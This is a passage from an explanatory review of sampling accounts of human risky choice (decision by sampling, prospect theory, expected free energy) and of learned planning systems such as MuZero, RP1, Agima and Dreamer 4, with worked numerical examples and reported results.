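| BEAST | 1%, 50% or 0%, depending on the method | after a fixed number of samples |
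| Decision by sampling | the samples are remembered amounts | varies between versions |
| Query theory | the samples are reasons | after the person has gone through the questions |

### When one sample is enough

If thinking takes time, it can be worth drawing very few samples, even when the samples are fair. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) consider a person choosing between two actions, only one of which is right, such as taking a bridge or a tunnel to the airport. Each sample is an imagined traffic pattern that favours one route, and the person takes the route that most samples favour.

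Suppose the chance that the bridge is right could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. A person who guesses is right 50% of the time, and one who knows the exact chance is right 75% of the time. A single sample already gets the person to 67%. If acting takes 10 seconds and each sample takes 1, the results over 1,000 seconds are:

| Samples per decision | Share of decisions right | Decisions made | Right decisions |
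|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 67% | 91 | 61 |
| 3 | 70% | 77 | 54 |

One sample is best here, because taking more uses time the person could spend on further decisions. When samples take less time, or mistakes are penalised, taking more is better. People seem to adjust the number they take accordingly. Across 25 earlier experiments, Vul and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between how much was at stake and how many samples people seemed to use.

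This argument assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. With the £101 gamble, neither choice is a mistake, since both options are worth £2. But if the prize were £1,001, the gamble would be worth £11, and a person who took one fair sample would still choose the sure £2 99% of the time. So using very few samples is sensible when the outcomes matter about equally, but risky when a rare one matters much more than the rest.

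### Typing out imagined outcomes

Researchers mostly test these theories by fitting them to people's choices. Spicer and colleagues instead asked people to report what they imagined. They ran two online experiments, with 52 and 51 people, using eight pairs of options that included the £101 gamble. For each pair, people imagined drawing balls marked with payoffs from two jars, one for each option. They spent two minutes typing the outcomes, alternating between the jars, and then chose an option. At the end, the researchers played one of each person's choices for real and paid 5% of any winnings. In the second experiment, people also made all eight choices before typing anything.

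If people had typed each outcome as often as it would really occur, a graph of typed share against true probability would have a slope of 1. The slopes in the two experiments were 0.80 and 0.70, so people typed rare outcomes too often and common ones not often enough. According to the fitted lines, an outcome with a 1% chance makes up about 7% of responses in the first experiment and 11% in the second. These shares are much higher than standard decision field theory predicts and much lower than the 50% predicted by utility-weighted sampling, and the distracted version's prediction is the closest to them.

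An outcome's value had no detectable effect on how often people typed it. Spicer and colleagues estimated that an extra £100 raised an outcome's share by less than one percentage point. People did type large payoffs too often, but apparently because these were usually rare. This counts against utility-weighted sampling, but the test was not ideal because it used each outcome's value, whereas the theory uses its distance from the alternative. The researchers add that their payoffs may not have been extreme enough.

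People's first responses showed no significant bias, with slopes of 1.10 and 0.93, neither significantly different from 1. People also repeated themselves less often than they would have if each response had been independent. In the first experiment, 57% of responses repeated the one before, compared with an expected 63%. In the second, it was 54% compared with 60%. Avoiding repeats may cause the bias towards rare outcomes, because someone who doesn't want to type £1 again can only type £101. It would also explain why the first response, which can't be a repeat, showed no such bias.

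The researchers then tested 12 rules for predicting people's choices from the outcomes they had typed. Expected utility, with utility set to the square root of the payoff, predicted choices best. Its lead was clear in the first experiment. In the second, the second-best rule's likelihood was 31% of its likelihood, just below the one-third cutoff for a serious rival. Adding the typed outcomes to the stated odds raised prediction accuracy from 67% to 72% in the first experiment and from 78% to 80% in the second.

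The £101 gamble shows how biased samples can change a choice under this rule. The square roots of 101, 1 and 2 are about 10.05, 1 and 1.41. With the true odds, the gamble is worth

(0.01 × 10.05) + (0.99 × 1) = 1.09

so the person should take the sure £2, which is worth 1.41. If the £101 makes up 7% of what the person imagines, the gamble is worth

(0.07 × 10.05) + (0.93 × 1) = 1.63

and the person should take it. People may therefore be combining outcomes much as expected utility requires, but starting from a biased set of outcomes.

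Typing may also have made people more willing to take risks. In the second experiment, 24 of the 46 people in the analysis took the £101 gamble before typing, and 32 took it afterwards. The riskier option became more popular in seven of the eight pairs. However, the experiment had no comparison group. Spicer and colleagues checked an earlier experiment in which people chose twice without typing and found no increase, but it had different participants and a different design.

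Neither experiment was preregistered, and the outcomes people type may differ from those they imagine silently. People usually take about ten seconds over such a choice, not two minutes, so they may imagine only a few outcomes. If those outcomes resemble the first typed responses, they are unbiased, which makes it hard to explain why half the people took the £101 gamble before typing anything. People may also have typed £101 more often because they already liked the gamble, rather than liking the gamble because they had typed £101.

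### Do large outcomes get extra weight?

Other studies suggest that an outcome's size does matter. In a survey by Lieder and colleagues, people estimated how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events). Estimates for murder were more than 150 times too high, while those for headaches were slightly too low. But murder is much rarer than headaches, so people who pull all their guesses towards the middle would produce a similar pattern.

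Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tried to separate the effect of an outcome's rarity from the effect of its size. Participants learned the odds by choosing between doors and seeing the reward from each. People who learn this way usually act as if rare outcomes were even rarer than they are, the opposite of what they do when they read the odds.

In one group, people could gain 4 points for certain or take a 10% chance of gaining 40. In the other, they could lose 36 for certain or take a gamble with a 90% chance of losing 40 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. In both groups, someone who recalled three fair samples of the gamble would miss the rare, good outcome 73% of the time and would gamble the other 27%. People gambled 24% of the time when the rare outcome was a gain of 40, the best result in the task, but only 7% of the time when it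 was an unremarkable zero.

Mason and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model that takes three samples and slightly favours extreme outcomes. But one group was gambling with gains and the other with losses, so the same difference would appear if people simply take more risks with gains than with losses. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* found that people who learned 50–50 odds from experience did take more risks with gains, though it too suggests that extreme outcomes may be the cause.

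Large outcomes also seem to get extra weight when people plan ahead. Deng and colleagues gave 50 people decision trees with two choices, each followed by a chance event with two equally likely results. They designed the trees so that people who planned their second choice would make a different first choice from people who didn't. In the harder trees, only 44% of first choices matched a perfect planner's, compared with 96% of second choices.

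A model that plans by imagining paths through the decision tree fitted 26 of the 50 people best. The other 24 were fitted better by a version that treats their own later choice as a coin toss, so it averages the values of the later options when it should take the highest. In the fitted models, many people also imagined the larger of two equally likely payoffs more often than the smaller. Rarity can't explain this bias, since the payoffs were equally likely, but the researchers inferred it from people's choices and did not observe what they imagined.

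### Adding instead of multiplying

Researchers can also use brain recordings to find out what people imagine silently. Russek, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Heuristics in risky decision-making relate to preferential representation of information*, used magnetoencephalography to record brain activity in 19 people as they chose between a safe number of points and a gamble with two outcomes. A picture stood for each outcome. On each trial, people learned what each picture was worth and then saw a symbol for the odds. The pictures were gone by then, so the researchers could look for signs of them in brain activity while people decided.

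People's choices fitted a sum better than an expected value:

(weight 1 × difference in probability) + (weight 2 × difference in reward)

Under this rule, raising the chance of a win from 40% to 60% adds the same amount to the score whatever the prize. In an expected-value calculation, it would add 9 points for a prize of 45 and 15 points for a prize of 75. The researchers chose the rule because it was simple and easy to fit, and they don't claim that people literally add.

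The brains of people who relied more on probability tended to represent the likelier outcome of the gamble, while the brains of those who relied more on reward tended to represent the outcomes needed to compare rewards. Consistent with this, participants in a behavioural experiment with 88 people were faster to detect pictures of the outcomes that their choices seemed to depend on. So a person may depart from expected reward by considering only some of the outcomes.

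### Other ways to score an option

The best-known rival to expected utility is *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Two of the pairs of options that Spicer and colleagues used show why many psychologists prefer it. In the earlier experiment, 44% of people preferred an 80% chance of £4 to a sure £3, but 58% preferred a 20% chance of £4 to a 25% chance of £3. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by four. Whatever a person's utilities are, this can't change which option has the higher expected utility.

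Prospect theory explains this by replacing each probability with a *decision weight*. With typical estimates Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, an 80% chance gets a weight of only about 61%, while certainty keeps its full weight, which makes the sure £3 more attractive. A 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.5%, so the theory also predicts that people will take the £101 gamble. People judge payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra pound matters less than the last.

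The weight of 5.5% is close to the 5.9% of samples in which the distracted person imagined the £101. Decision weights may therefore summarize which outcomes come to mind. Prospect theory applies just as well to people who imagine nothing. But its usual weights can't explain why people who learn the odds from experience show the opposite bias.

It has also predicted choices less well than BEAST. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) tested several theories on 48 new gambles. For each theory, they estimated how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the theory did. The number was about 15 for BEAST, 7 for the best version of prospect theory and 3 for decision by sampling. The comparison slightly favored BEAST because it could be fitted to extra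 kinds of problems.

Some people may not combine an option's possible outcomes at all. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) looked for simple rules in the choices of 686 people. One rule is to compare only the most likely payoff of each option, as a deterministic optimiser does, which would lead someone to choose the sure £2 over the £101 gamble. Another is to follow the most striking contrast between payoffs, which would lead them to choose the gamble. About 53% of people relied on a few such rules more consistently than the BEAST model could explain, though the average effect was small.

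*Expected free energy* is a different kind of rival, because it changes what counts as a good outcome. It comes from active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. In simplified form, the agent chooses the action with the highest

expected preference for the outcomes + expected information gain

Expected free energy is the negative of this sum, so the agent minimises it. The information gain is how much the agent expects to reduce its uncertainty about the world. If there is a 20% chance of an accident on the bridge, a reliable traffic report removes about 0.72 bits of uncertainty.

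If the driver has to take the bridge anyway to catch a train, this report is worth nothing to an agent that maximises expected reward, but it is still worth 0.72 bits under expected free energy. Valuing information this way can help an agent that doesn't plan far enough ahead to see how the information will be useful, and it fits the fact that people are curious. It can also make an agent spend time learning things it will never use. We can't tell which score people use from gambles with stated odds, because those gambles leave almost nothing to learn. A better test would be to offer people information that can't affect any later choice and see what they would give up to get it.

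## Learned systems that search imagined futures before acting

A driver who hears that the motorway exit is closed can find a better route before leaving home. The basic argument for planning at the moment of action is that an agent only has to deal with the situation it is in, using its latest observation and current goal, whereas a stored policy has to cover every situation in advance. The agent can also search for longer when it has more time, and it can reject a disastrous action before taking it, which matters most when the action can't be undone.

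For decades, chess programs have chosen moves by searching possible futures, using the rules of the game as a perfect world model. A robot or a program that plays video games usually has no such model, so it has to learn one from experience and then search with it.

### MuZero's learned model

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, from the AI lab DeepMind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, which are all neural networks:

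- The *representation function* turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state, a set of numbers that stands for the current situation.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and gives a policy (how promising each action looks) and a value (the return to expect from there).

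In symbols, these are

s₀ = h(observations)

r, s′ = g(s, a)

p, v = f(s)

MuZero trains its three networks together on recorded play. It runs its model forward for five steps using the recorded actions, then adjusts the networks so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match the returns that followed, and the predicted policies match those its search produced at the time. The hidden states don't have to resemble the screen or the board, so the model can leave out details that never affect the score, such as the colour of a background.

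### From simulations to a move

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The search consists of many simulations, and each simulation has three stages.

In the *selection* stage, the program starts at the current state and follows the tree it has built so far. At each state, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found for action a, P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all actions in that state. The number c is about 1.25. The first term favours actions that have led to high values, and the second favours actions to which the policy network gives a high probability but which the search has hardly tried.

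The *expansion* stage begins when the program reaches an action it hasn't tried from that state. The program uses the dynamics function to predict the next hidden state and adds this state to the tree. It then estimates the state's value with the prediction function instead of playing the game out to the end.

In the *backup* stage, the program works back along the path. For each action, it adds the predicted rewards that follow to the value at the end of the path, with the usual discounts, and includes the total in that action's average.

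Suppose a program is solving a puzzle. A value is the chance of success, and there are no rewards along the way. The program has two possible first actions, A and B, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An untried action starts with an average of 0. The new values in the table are invented, but the scores are calculated from the formula.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Action tried | Value of the new state | New average |
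|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (tie) | 0.3 | A: 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.50 | A | 0.1 | A: 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.71 | B | 0.7 | B: 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.13 | B | 0.6 | B: 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.98 | B | 0.8 | B: 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.98 | B | 0.7 | B: 0.70 |

In the second simulation, the program has already expanded the state after A, so it goes one step deeper and evaluates a state two actions away. The same happens with B from the fourth simulation on.

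The program then chooses a move using the visit counts, which are 2 for A and 4 for B. The probability of choosing action a is

N(a)^(1/T) / Σ N(b)^(1/T)

The program picks B two-thirds of the time when T is 1 and about 94% of the time when T is 0.25. MuZero lowered T during its training on Atari games, so it tried more varied moves early on and chose the best ones more consistently later. Visit counts are safer to use than averages because an action that the search has tried only once may have a high average by luck.

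When the policy network ranks one action highest but the search selects another, training moves the policy towards the search's selection. The search therefore improves the policy that guides later searches.

MuZero played chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had the rules built in, and played Go slightly better. It also beat the best previous program, which was model-free, on 42 of 57 Atari games. It ran 800 simulations per search in the board games and 50 in the Atari games.

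The clearest evidence for planning at the moment of action is that MuZero, once trained, plays Go better when it has more time to search. It searched for about a tenth of a second per move in training, but its play kept improving with searches of up to ten seconds, and it played about as well as a program that searched using the real rules. More search helped only slightly in the Atari games, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played well in those games using only its policy network, which raises the question of whether search beats a trained policy at all.

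### Adding chance to the search

MuZero averages over the different actions it might take later. These averages can look like expected rewards, but the search never includes two possible results of the same action, because the dynamics function predicts one next state for each action.

On the drive to work, this would keep the search from finding the best plan, which is to take the motorway and leave it at the exit only if there is a jam. The model predicts the same hidden state at the exit whether the road is clear or jammed, so the search can't plan a different action for each case. Even if the model has learned the correct average times, a search that looks past the exit estimates 32.5 minutes for the motorway and prefers the back road, at 32. Replanning at the exit doesn't help, because the driver has already taken the back road.

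Stochastic MuZero, described in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022), corrects this by splitting each step in two. The agent's action first leads to an *afterstate*, the situation after the agent has acted but before any chance event. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state. The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the search chooses an action with MuZero's selection rule, and chance nodes, where it draws an outcome using the probabilities that the model predicts. The search's averages therefore approach expected rewards.

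Nobody tells the program what the chance outcomes are. In training, an extra network looks at what really happened next and sums it up by picking one code from a fixed list. The model then learns to predict, from the afterstate alone, how likely each code is. In backgammon it learned to use 21 codes, which is the number of different rolls of two dice. In Go, where nothing is random, it used only one. (Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, had already searched over learned codes like these, and beat a version of MuZero that learned from fixed records.)

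Stochastic MuZero did much better than MuZero on 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together on a four-by-four grid. After every move, a new tile appears in a random empty cell. It is a 2 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1, so a move that leaves six empty cells has 12 possible outcomes. The two systems did equally well at Go, which suggests that the chance nodes made the difference in 2048.

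It also did better at 2048 than earlier programs that had the real rules, but another program that uses the real rules soon overtook it. That program, described in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2023), scores boards by their patterns of tiles. It averaged 625,377 points, the highest score of any learning program at the time. So a learned model isn't necessarily the best choice when the rules are available.

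In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat GNUbg, a strong conventional program, at its "Grandmaster" setting with a much smaller search. GNUbg searches three moves ahead, covering about 20 legal moves and 21 dice rolls each time, or several million positions on average. Stochastic MuZero played better the more simulations it ran.

### Planning with continuous actions

A search tree needs a list of actions, but a robot arm can move by any amount in any direction. One solution is to search only a random sample of the possible actions, as a version called Sampled MuZero does, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Another is to do without a tree and sample whole plans. The usual method is the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM:

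1. Draw a few hundred random sequences of actions.
2. Run each one through the world model to predict where it would lead.
3. Score the predicted end states and keep the best few sequences.
4. Draw new sequences that resemble the ones it kept, and repeat.

Suppose a robot has to push a cube 11 centimetres, and the model predicts that the cube moves exactly as far as the robot pushes. The first round tries pushes of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 16 centimetres. The best two are 12 and 8, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The second round draws new pushes around that average and might try 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13. The best two are now 11 and 10, so the third round searches a narrower range. A related method, MPPI, keeps all the plans but gives more weight to those with better scores.

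The planner usually does this in *latent space*, where the model predicts compact lists of numbers, like MuZero's hidden states, instead of pictures. One such model is V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on video. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the large models that robots can use for planning. The operator shows the robot a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to that picture in latent space.

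The cross-entropy method may test thousands of plans, but with a model like V-JEPA 2, it evaluates each plan using only one predicted future. If a cube slips out of the gripper one time in five, the planner can't identify a firmer grip as safer unless the model predicts a slip.

### Learning how to improve a plan

CEM needs a lot of computation. In the experiments in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026), it used 9,000 rollouts for each decision. The paper's own system, RP1, uses nine because it has learned how to improve a plan instead of relying on random samples.

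RP1 first learns a critic, a network that estimates how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. It then starts with a blank plan and uses the world model to predict where the plan would lead. The critic scores the predicted end state, and RP1 calculates how a small change to each action would alter the score. A second network takes the plan, the score and these sensitivities, and produces a better plan. It receives no other information about the situation or the goal, so it can't just memorise which actions suit which situation and has to learn a general way of improving plans. RP1 repeats this process several times before the robot moves.

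The critic matters because distance in latent space can be a poor guide to how many steps away a goal is. In the TwoRoom task, the agent must go through a doorway to reach the next room, so a spot just behind the wall looks close but takes many steps to reach. Better predictions alone can't fix this. Sommer and Schilling prove that stretching the latent space of a perfectly accurate model can make either of two goals the nearer one without changing any of the model's predictions.

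The table shows how often each planner succeeded with one of the two world models tested. The tasks are simulations seen through a camera, and include moving a two-jointed arm to a target position (Reacher) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube).

| Task | CEM, scored by distance | CEM, scored by the critic | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | 13% | 73% | 99% |
| Reacher, strict target | 80% | 63% | 95% |
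| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 74% | 80% | 93% |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58% | 78% | 85% |

The Cube results understate the differences between the planners, because a robot that does nothing succeeds on 56% of the nearer goals and 45% of the farther ones. On the nearer goals, RP1 solved the equivalent of 83% of the tasks that an idle robot would fail, compared with 55% for CEM with the critic.

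RP1 reduces planning time by less than it reduces the number of rollouts, because a graphics chip can run many of CEM's rollouts at once. RP1 was 13 times faster than CEM when planning for one robot, and 67 times faster when planning for 50 on the same chip. But it must be retrained for every new world model and every new distance to the goal. Like the planners it replaces, it scores each plan by one predicted end state, so it doesn't account for chance.

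### Imagining in words and pictures

Agents built on large language models can also predict consequences before acting, but many reason about what they have seen so far and then act, so they discover a mistake only after making it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, added a world model that is itself a language model. Given the current situation and an action, it writes a description of what happens next. Before each action, the agent decides how many steps to look ahead, which can be zero. It imagines that many steps, considers whether they bring it closer to its goal or cause a problem, and then chooses a real action. The agent uses only one imagined course of events per decision, although a language model could write several.

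One of the benchmarks used to test the agent was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. ReAct, an agent that reasons and acts without a world model, completed 19% of the tasks when running on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Adding imagination raised this to 41% with no further training of the agent. Most of the gain came from tasks that involved finding and moving objects. On tasks that involved heating something, the agent with imagination did no better than ReAct.

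A second version learns how far to look ahead. Liu and colleagues first had it copy expert actions, and labelled each one with the amount of lookahead that made the expert's action easiest to predict, minus a penalty for each extra step. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

task reward − (penalty × steps imagined) − fixed cost per action

This version completed 89% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 71% for an agent that had only copied experts. But without the reinforcement learning stage, the version with imagination also completed only 71%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from imagination, because the agent without imagination was never trained with reinforcement learning.

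*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agentic Imagination, or Agima, a single model that proposes an action, generates a picture of the result, and judges the picture before deciding what to do next. In Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a bad push can leave a box permanently stuck against a wall. The researchers trained Agima on puzzles with two boxes and tested it on puzzles with four. It saw the real board only once every five moves. Agima solved 40% of the puzzles, while a version of the same model trained to give actions without pictures solved 2%. The gap is very large partly because the version without pictures was weak; GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, solved 20%.

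To check that Agima used its pictures, the researchers replaced them as it planned:

| What Agima saw after each imagined move | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own predicted picture | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| A blank picture | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| The last real picture | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| The true result of the move | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

Agima clearly depended on what the pictures showed. When given blank pictures in the maze, it did worse than the version that never used pictures, which succeeded 23% of the time, so the blank pictures may also have interfered with its choices.

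Agima can also learn to compare whole plans. In one set of Pacman levels, the nearest food looks safe, but a player who takes it first can't escape the ghost later. Agima succeeded on 22% of these levels when it imagined a single plan, and on 54% after learning to compare two. It still predicts only one picture for each action, so it compares different choices without considering the different outcomes that chance could produce from the same choice.

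The researchers then trained Agima with reinforcement learning on three-box puzzles, rewarding it only for solving them. Before this training, it often imagined a second plan even when the first looked fine. Afterwards, it did so only when it predicted that the first would fail. The version without pictures also improved on the training puzzles after the same training, but it still solved almost none of the specially difficult test puzzles. The versions with imagination improved on both. This is good evidence that imagination adds something reinforcement learning alone does not, at least in a puzzle with no randomness.

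### When search exploits the model's mistakes

In Pacman, Agima did more than twice as well with true pictures as with its own. Model errors are the main objection to planning with a learned model. Searching harder can make them worse, because a planner looks for the highest-scoring plan, and a plan can score well just because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are each worth 10, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the highest estimate will be about 15. With 10,000 plans, it will be nearly 18. When some plans really are better than others, a large enough search may choose a plan whose value is badly overestimated instead of a better one.

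Sommer and Schilling saw this happen with RP1. In some failed attempts to move the cube, the gripper missed it, but the world model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway, so RP1 had found plans that worked only in the model's predictions. They let the robot carry out its plans, trained the world model on the results, and then retrained the planner. Success on the nearer goals rose from 93% to 95% with one world model and from 85% to 93% with the other. False grasps became much rarer, but the planner could still exploit other errors.

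The problem is worst for unfamiliar actions. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero on three games without randomness and compared its predictions with what happened. The errors grew as the model looked further ahead. They were also larger for sequences of actions that MuZero was unlikely to take, because it had seldom seen their results in training.

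Jinke He and colleagues then let the search explore freely by giving every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. This search failed completely in a spacecraft-landing game and in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Search did better when the policy network guided it, because the policy favours familiar actions, and the model is more accurate about those.

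Search should help most in situations unlike those the policy was trained on, but a learned model is least reliable there, which weakens part of the case for planning at the moment of action. MuZero can improve on its policy through search, but mostly by choosing among actions that the policy already rates as fairly probable.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) investigated why MuZero plays surprisingly well. They trained it together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game. They tested two board games, Go on a small board and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games.

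The decoded boards were accurate for the first few imagined moves and then became blurred. The Atari pictures got worse faster, especially for small moving objects such as balls and ghosts. One reason may be that MuZero trains on only five imagined steps at a time. The decoder also caused some of the errors. It failed to show the ball in Breakout even when decoding a real observation with no imagined steps, so a missing ball doesn't prove that the model had lost the information about it.

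In Gomoku, the imagined futures included impossible moves, such as putting a stone on an occupied square or playing on after somebody had won. These mistakes did little harm. The predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves after the end of the game, so a won position still counted as won.

MuZero also benefits from averaging its value estimates. Suppose a position is worth 0.6, and the model gives values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 to four states further down the same line of play. Each value is wrong by at least 0.1, but their average is 0.6. Guei and colleagues found that errors in Go partly cancelled out this way. In Pong, the errors were mostly in the same direction, so averaging didn't reduce them, but they stayed within a narrow range. Planners such as CEM and RP1 score each plan by a single predicted end state, so they can't average out errors this way.

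Averaging over more simulations doesn't always improve play, though. When Guei and colleagues gave MuZero more simulations, it played better at Go and Gomoku and no differently at Pong, where its score was already nearly the best possible. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, it played worse once the search reached thousands of simulations, probably because errors had built up. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that their world model for ALFWorld got more facts wrong the further ahead it predicted, and that the agent did best when it imagined three steps.

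## Learned systems that practise in imagination and act without searching

A program can plan in advance, like a driver who works out a new route the night before. During training, it imagines many possible futures and adjusts its policy based on the results. It then chooses each action by applying the policy once, without searching.

The best argument for this design is that a program has more time to practise before a decision than during it. An experienced player of the video game Minecraft needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which is 24,000 actions at 20 actions a second. The cross-entropy planner in the previous section used 9,000 rollouts per decision, so if it planned separately for every action, it would need 216 million rollouts to look for one diamond. A program that practises beforehand can run its rollouts without a time limit. It can also use each one for many later decisions,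 because what it learns in one imagined cave applies to similar caves.

### Dyna

Richard Sutton set out the design in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). After each real step, a Dyna program updates its stored values and its world model. It then picks some states and actions, uses the world model to predict what would follow, and updates the stored values from these imagined steps just as it would from real ones.

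One version of Dyna uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β × [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, β is the learning rate, and V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. This is the prediction-error rule that model-free learners use.

Repeating this update brings the stored value close to the expected reward, even though the program never adds up probabilities. The bridge takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 90 minutes with probability 0.2. If its stored value is −34 and the learning rate is 0.1, an imagined 20-minute crossing raises the value by 1.4 and a 90-minute crossing lowers it by 5.6. The quick crossings come up four times as often, so the changes cancel out on average and the value stays around −34. A smaller learning rate keeps it closer. In the morning, the driver compares this number with −30 for the ring road and takes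 the ring road, without thinking about accidents.

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna in a small maze with a reward only at the goal. Without imagined steps, the program learned about one more step of the route on each trip, counting back from the goal. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

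### How Dreamer practises

Sutton's maze was small enough for a table of values. Danijar Hafner and colleagues have extended the idea to tasks that a program sees as pictures, in a series of programs called Dreamer. *MuDreamer* (2024), which builds on the third version, outlines the method:

1. The program trains a world model on its stored experience. The model turns each picture into a latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues.
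2. The program starts rollouts from states it remembers. The policy network chooses the imagined actions.
3. A value network learns to predict the returns in these rollouts.
4. The policy network learns to choose actions that lead to higher imagined returns.

The program then uses the new policy in the real task, stores what happens, and repeats the process. Because each imagined sequence starts from a stored state, the program can practise the end of a game without imagining the beginning.

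Imagined rollouts are much shorter than a game, so the value network has to stand in for everything after the last imagined step. Dreamer scores each step with

R = r + γ × [(1 − λ)v + λR′]

where v is the value network's estimate for the next state, R′ is the same score calculated one step later, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose γ is 1, λ is 0.5 and there is no immediate reward. If v is 0.4 and R′ is 0.8, the score is 0.6. If the value network had predicted only 0.4 for the current state, the action did better than expected, and training makes it more likely.

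The value network gives similar values to similar states, so its estimate for a state averages the outcomes of many rollouts that passed through states like it. The policy learns from the difference between each rollout's outcome and this average. This averaging happens during training, before the program acts.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3 did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. It needed about 1,400 hours of play to learn to collect them. A robot can't safely practise for that long with a half-trained policy, which is one reason to test whether a program can learn from recordings alone.

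### Diamonds from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that practises in imagination and acts without searching. It was trained on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict the recordings, then to copy the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, it practised inside its world model. It did not play the real game until it was tested in 1,000 one-hour games in random worlds.

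| Agent | Made a stone pickaxe | Made an iron pickaxe | Found a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copying players, trained from scratch | 54% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Copying players, starting from Google's Gemma 3 model | 77% | 11% | 0% |
| Copying players, starting from the world model | 89% | 17% | 0% |
| The same, plus practice in imagination (Dreamer 4) | 90% | 29% | 0.7% |

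The last two rows show that practice made almost no difference to the easy steps but raised success with the iron pickaxe from 17% to 29%. It also cut the average time to make one, in successful games, from 17 minutes to 13. Only seven games produced a diamond, all of them played by the agent that had practised. If practice had made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 128. The second and fourth rows show that learning to predict the game also helped a great deal before any practice.

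The version of VPT in the table learned from 270,000 hours of online video, about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4 used. Another version did find diamonds, but only after 194,000 hours of play. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers gave Dreamer 4 an ordered list of 25 subtasks, such as chopping wood and building a furnace, and VPT had no list. A copying agent that started from the world model and had no list still made a stone pickaxe in 38% of games.

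The list of subtasks matters because Dreamer 4 discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. A reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds of play, counts for only about 5% of its full value, and a diamond 20 minutes away would count for almost nothing. Practice therefore improved how the agent carried out each subtask, but the researchers supplied the overall plan.

Hafner and colleagues also had to keep the world model from predicting success too often, which it would do if it were trained on too many successes. Half of their training data showed players completing a task, so they used that half to train the policy but not the world model.

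Dreamer 4 departs from expected reward in one respect. It counts only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, while earlier versions also counted by how much. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between the bridge, which averages 34 minutes, and a road with a level crossing, which takes 10 minutes with probability 0.4 and 40 minutes with probability 0.6. The road averages 28 minutes, and all trips together average 31. But 80% of bridge trips beat 31 minutes and only 40% of trips by the road do, so this rule favours the bridge. The rule should do little harm in Minecraft, where each subtask either succeeds or doesn't, because the action that succeeds more often is also the better one. The researchers chose it so that tasks with larger rewards wouldn't dominate training.

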